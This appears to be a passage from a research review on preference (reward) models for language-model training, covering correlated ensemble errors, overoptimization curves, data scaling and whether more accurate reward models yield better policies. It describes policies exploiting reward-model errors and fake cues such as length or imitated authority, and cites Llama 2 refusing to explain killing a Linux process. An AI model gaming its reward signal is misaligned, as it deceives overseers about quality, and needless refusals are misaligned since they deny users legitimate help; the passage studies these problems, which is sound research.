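These guarantees suit best-of-N better than reinforcement learning. They still hold when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same bounds throughout. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the models score inaccurately.

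### What an outside check adds

A developer can estimate shared errors by comparing the ensemble with an outside judge, but the judge's mistakes distort the estimate. If the judge underrates a response by 1 point, every model in the ensemble appears to overrate it by an extra point, which looks like a shared error. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, but using a noisy judge gave an estimate of 1.626.

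The developer can fix this by measuring the ensemble's errors against two outside judges separately, then calculating the covariance between the two sets of measurements. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, they cancel out on average. In the same simulation, this method gave an estimate of 0.623.

Judges whose mistakes are unrelated to the ensemble's are hard to find for matters of taste. Afrin and Shihab compared two preference models built on different base models, Llama and Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the latter. Pairing a preference model with an exact answer checker would work better, but only where answers are right or wrong. People can judge open-ended responses, but if they favour long answers and the ensemble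 learned from annotators who did too, comparing their judgements with the ensemble's won't reveal the bias.

The paper also uses two outside judges to derive a guaranteed limit on the chosen response's error. In a test with 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the uncertainty was so large that the limit added nothing to what the scoring scale already implied. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

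### Tests on real preference models

Afrin and Shihab also tested five public preference models from three families: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral. They used a sixth model as the outside judge. An ensemble of four, with members from all three families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

The researchers used the preference models to choose among 32 responses from each of two small language models. Using four preference models instead of one reduced the average overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80 points for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

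The figure of 1.5 could be too high or too low. Noise in the sixth model makes the ensemble's errors look more correlated than they are, but any mistakes the sixth model shares with the ensemble go unnoticed.

A second test avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of them. Choosing answers by the average score of all five preference models gave a correct answer to 10% of the questions, 2.8 percentage points more than single models achieved on average. Other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, were not reliably better than the plain average. Only 3% of all the answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger language models.

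### Models from different companies

Combining models from different companies helps less if they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do this on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

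Sharing a developer or an architecture increased the overlap only modestly. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that shared neither would still choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, according to the researchers' regression. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

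Goel and colleagues also found that language models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. When they asked a large Qwen model to mark answers without a key, it rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This suggests a drawback to Meta's practice of starting a preference model from its own chat model, which gives the preference model the policy's knowledge but may also pass on its mistakes.

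*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on panels of judges. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so by the formula above they were equivalent to two independent judges. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5%.

Kohli also tested the nine models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of questions:

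- The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of models with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6.
- Two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, hardly more than the 0.39 for models from different families.
- When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.
- Asking the models to reason in writing made their errors more alike and reduced their worth to 1.9.

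Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent judges as panels of models. This comparison favours people because the majority view among them was counted as correct, so any mistake that most of them made was missed.

These studies tested general language models giving answers or verdicts, so the correlations they found may not match those between preference models' scores. The findings still matter for preference models because developers often use several language models to label comparisons, as Skywork did. If those models share a mistake, their vote can turn it into a training label.

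### Choosing what to label

Developers can also use an ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Christiano and colleagues did this, and it reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of their robot and game tasks.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried the same approach with summaries and found no benefit. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained a label for the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the preference model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

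To find out why, they trained a preference model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and measured the correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error. It was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

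Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their networks from scratch. The later results in *Helping or Herding?* support Gleave and Irving's explanation. Afrin and Shihab's analysis suggests a further reason. Members disagree where they make individual errors, which averaging already reduces. An error they all share causes no disagreement, so the examples it affects are never chosen for labelling.

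*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reported a more favourable result, finding that scores with low estimated uncertainty were far more reliable than others. This is consistent with the earlier result, because disagreement can identify many bad scores and still miss the mistakes that all members of an ensemble share. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the preference model's size and initialization mattered most.

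### Where shared mistakes come from

Combining more diverse models can most clearly reduce the mistakes that come from shared pretraining. Changing only the pretraining seed helped, even though the models had the same architecture and drew their text from the same collection. Pretraining several large models is expensive, but a developer can combine open models from different companies for much less. Kohli found a small difference between models from the same family and models from different families, which suggests that the benefit may be limited.

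Ensemble members can also share mistakes because they learn from the same annotators. If annotators tend to miss factual errors in confident answers, every member trained on their choices can learn to do the same, whatever its pretraining. Training each member on a different random part of the data reduces the influence of individual wrong labels, but the annotators' common habits appear in every part. Training members on labels from different groups of annotators could correct habits that differ between the groups, but averaging the members' scores would also blend together real differences of taste.

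Some mistakes come from relying on cues such as length, confident tone or citations, which often accompany good answers but are easy to fake. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open preference models on 13 kinds of exploit. For the legal and policy questions, a language model made each bad response by adding one flaw to a good one while keeping its length and structure. On one type of exploit that imitates authority, they preferred the good response in 34% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model. On one type of broken reasoning, all eight models did so in only 46% to 79% of pairs.

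An ensemble could help with the fake authority, because some models already handle it well. Two of the eight models have 3 billion parameters and start from Llama 3.2, but one preferred the good response 44% of the time and the other 85%. Something in their later training must account for the difference, so developers could vary that training as well as the base model. An ensemble is less likely to help with the broken reasoning, since no model handled it well. However, the models may have failed on different pairs, in which case averaging would still help.

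If a cue such as length or polish accompanies quality throughout the training data, every member of the ensemble is likely to learn it. Developers can weaken the link by adding pairs in which the flawed response is as long and polished as the good one. This improves what each member learns, even if the members don't differ.

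## Whether a more accurate preference model produces a better policy

Developers usually choose a preference model by its agreement with annotators, but their goal is a better policy. A model can agree with annotators on most comparisons and still produce a bad policy because of overoptimization. Raising agreement is therefore worth the effort only if it improves the policy.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers train the preference model to predict annotators' choices and train the policy to raise the preference model's score. They then judge the policy by benchmarks or by how often people prefer it to other chatbots. Progress at one stage doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. The term comes from work on robots and other agents that learn to predict how their surroundings respond and then plan with those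 predictions. In that work, the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best performance.

Their example is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. They suggest that preference models score safety warnings too highly, and that policies then overuse them. They also warn that engineers make a mismatch between the stages more likely by looking for training runs in which the score rises steadily. The paper contains no experiments of its own, so it explains how a mismatch could arise but not how often one does.

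### Two curves for overoptimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully, with a large "gold" preference model in place of the human judge. They found that one formula described best-of-N and another described reinforcement learning. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

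Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the preference model's errors cancel the improvement. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

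They trained preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons. Larger models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed in reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a gain of 1.25, with about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion responses. In practice, the developer would run out of computing power before overoptimization set in.

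More comparisons also helped, once there were about 2,000. Preference models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, whether that loss came from their size or their data. This pattern would make held-out loss a good guide to the final policy, but Gao and colleagues call their evidence for it weak. Coste and colleagues' five models, which differed only in their random seeds, didn't follow it.

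The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods such as DPO, which have no separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a good fit, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. A simpler quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall that it describes.

The main objection is that these experiments use a gold model in place of people. Lambert complained on Interconnects in 2023 that public research on overoptimization relied on simulated preference models, which he thought would never be as good as those behind GPT-4 and Claude. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment captures the difference between a preference model and its labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people actually want.

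### How much a comparison can buy

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of more data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their argument runs as follows:

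1. Suppose the values of all possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the starting policy picks among them without knowing their values.
2. The starting policy writes responses at least $t$ standard deviations above average with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. A policy that writes only such responses has a KL divergence of about $t^2/2$. A limit of $K$ therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
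3. The $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, and only a fraction $p$ of these suit any given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about other responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of about $2pM$. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.
4. Both limits apply at once, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log(1+2pM))}$.
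5. A developer can come close to this limit by choosing about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. The policy then picks the best suitable response that the KL limit allows. When $M$ and $K$ are large, this gives at least about 70% of the maximum.

Random mistakes in the labels don't change the form of the result, because with enough comparisons, the share each response wins still gives a good ranking. Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to let the policy move. A hundred times as many comparisons justifies raising the KL limit by up to 4.6. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a looser one gives the policy more room to exploit the preference model's errors.

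When data is the constraint, returns diminish steeply. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by $\sqrt{13.8/9.2}$, an increase of about 22%, because the logarithms of those numbers are 9.2 and 13.8. Another hundredfold increase in comparisons would add 15%. These figures ignore $p$. If only one response in 100 suits a given prompt, the first increase in data raises the gain by about 41%, so extra data helps more when each comparison is relevant to fewer prompts. When the KL limit is the constraint, extra comparisons don't raise the achievable gain.

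Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia to test the effect of the amount of training data. A small Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They used each preference model to choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached at any number of responses.

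For the smallest preference model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. The new formula explained at least 97% of the variation at every size with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. It fitted equally well when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

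This is strong evidence that gains grow far more slowly than the data, but it hardly distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$, which explained 99.0% in the same test. With noisy labels, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest preference model and slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. If the gain were proportional to $\log M$, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 50%, compared with 22% under $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fitted curves also include a free starting level, so the 22% comes from the theory, not the measurements.

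The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts. They used the gold model to find the best stopping point, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They leave tests with human annotators and trained policies to future work.

### What accuracy predicts

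In the simplest case, a more accurate preference model produces better responses. Suppose the model's score is a response's true value plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. A model that puts 60% of random pairs in the right order then achieves 31% of the gain that a perfect model would achieve in best-of-N. This rises to 59% at 70% accuracy, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%. Going from 70% to 80% accuracy therefore adds 22 percentage points of the possible gain, compared with 5 for going from 90% to 100%.

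Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same assumption as a baseline and found that real preference models deviate from it. They trained ten models on the same data after reversing different proportions of the labels. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies for it. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured what share it achieved of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The proxies' accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 in best-of-N and 0.61 in reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

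The choice of test pairs affected how well a preference model's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs set the best responses against middling ones, while for best-of-N they set middling responses against poor ones. This is probably because reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so it ends up choosing mainly among good responses. Testing several responses per prompt instead of two also gave better predictions.

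In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine popular preference models to score 16 responses from a Llama model to each of 8,000 prompts. For each preference model, they used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama to favour the responses that model scored highest. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between these policies and some models without this training.

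Five of the nine policies scored higher than the original Llama model, and the other four scored slightly lower. The gap between the best and worst policies implies that people would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. The largest preference model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

The preference model's agreement with earlier Chatbot Arena users predicted a policy's score best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy scores. The first correlation is the most direct evidence that agreement with people matters, but it comes from only nine policies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Agreement was also the best of many predictors compared, and selecting the best one makes it look better than it is. The agreement test, the final votes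 and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so agreement may predict less well elsewhere.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning separately. In most of the benchmark, a preference model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. For the best-of-N test, 113 preference models chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on these tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that preference models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-N gains in coding and mathematics.

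The relationship did not hold in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 preference models. The table groups the preference models by the model they started from and the prompts in their training data. The last two columns give average scores on different sets of tasks, so the scores can't be compared across those columns. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

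| Preference models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

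Very poor preference models harmed the policy or barely helped it, but among models built on Tulu, higher accuracy didn't improve the policy further above a benchmark score of about 50. The three models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N, but they hardly improved the policy in reinforcement learning. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training. Changing the KL penalty didn't eliminate the gap, and the pattern was the same on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench.

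Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a top-scoring preference model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished preference model. This supports Meta's practice of starting the preference model from its own chat model. It also complicates the case for mixing models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes, since a model that makes different mistakes may also train a worse policy. But only three preference models came from outside the policy's lineage, all built on the same Llama model, and the paper doesn't establish why they did badly. The policy tests mostly measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so they provide little evidence about taste.

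### Accurate models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for why a more accurate preference model can fail to produce a better policy. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average score of the policy's responses. If a preference model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, training changes the policy only slowly, even if the model ranks the responses perfectly.

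Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and their true values are 3, 2 and 1.

| Response | True value | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while model 2 wrongly ranks C above B. But A scores only 0.01 above average under model 1, compared with 0.63 under model 2. When a simple policy with one adjustable number per response is trained on these scores, its average true value at first rises 45 times as fast with model 2. Model 1 would do at least as well in best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

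Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. The variance depends on the policy as well as the preference model. A model that separates good essays from bad ones may give nearly equal scores to the essays of a policy that always writes in the same style. The best preference model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

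To test this, the researchers used an existing preference model as the gold model and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They compared five ordinary preference models with an artificial one that kept the gold model's ranking but moved its scores closer together. Multiplying every score by a constant would also change the variance, so they first put all the models on a common scale.

The artificial model ranked every pair correctly, but the gold score rose much more slowly with it than with ordinary models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Early in training, one ordinary model raised the gold score more than the gold model did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because of the artificial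 model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

This result is mainly about speed. With longer training, the gold score levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and may fall. In a second experiment with public preference models, training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much. Developers need both accuracy and variance, and benchmarks that count only correct rankings don't measure variance.

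### What this means for each view

The source of the comparisons may matter more than their number. Malik and colleagues' results suggest matching the preference model's training prompts to those used for the policy. Razin and colleagues found that preference models trained the policy poorly when they ranked other models' responses well but not the policy's own. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the preference model in $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round.

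Alternative loss functions need to be tested by training policies with the resulting preference models. Gains of one or two points on a benchmark probably make little difference to reinforcement learning if the policy has already reached the plateau that Malik and colleagues found. But margins widen the gaps between scores and label smoothing narrows them, so either could change how fast a policy learns without changing the preference model's accuracy. Ensembles also need testing on policies, since their main purpose is to limit overoptimization.

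These studies leave most of the objections to preference models unanswered. Aouad and colleagues' theory and gold models both give each response a single true value, so neither can show what happens when people disagree or have circular preferences. Frick and colleagues used real votes, but the voters may have the same blind spots as annotators. If people's choices are a poor guide to what they value, a more accurate preference model could even make the policy worse by training it more efficiently to repeat their mistakes.

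None of these studies trained preference models on different amounts of human data, used each model to train a policy by reinforcement learning and then asked people to judge the policies. A decisive experiment would train preference models from the policy's own lineage on 10,000, 100,000 and a million human comparisons. It would measure each model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on the policy's responses, then use each model to train policies under several KL limits. One group of new judges would compare the policies' responses quickly, as annotators usually do, and another would have plenty of time and search tools.

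If agreement kept rising but neither group of judges saw an improvement in the policies, making the preference model more accurate would not be worthwhile. If only the hurried judges saw an improvement, the problem would be the choices themselves. The judging would be expensive, because reliably distinguishing a policy that beats the starting model 60% of the time from one that beats it 62% of the time would take about 9,000 votes on each, more than four times as many as Frick and colleagues collected per model.
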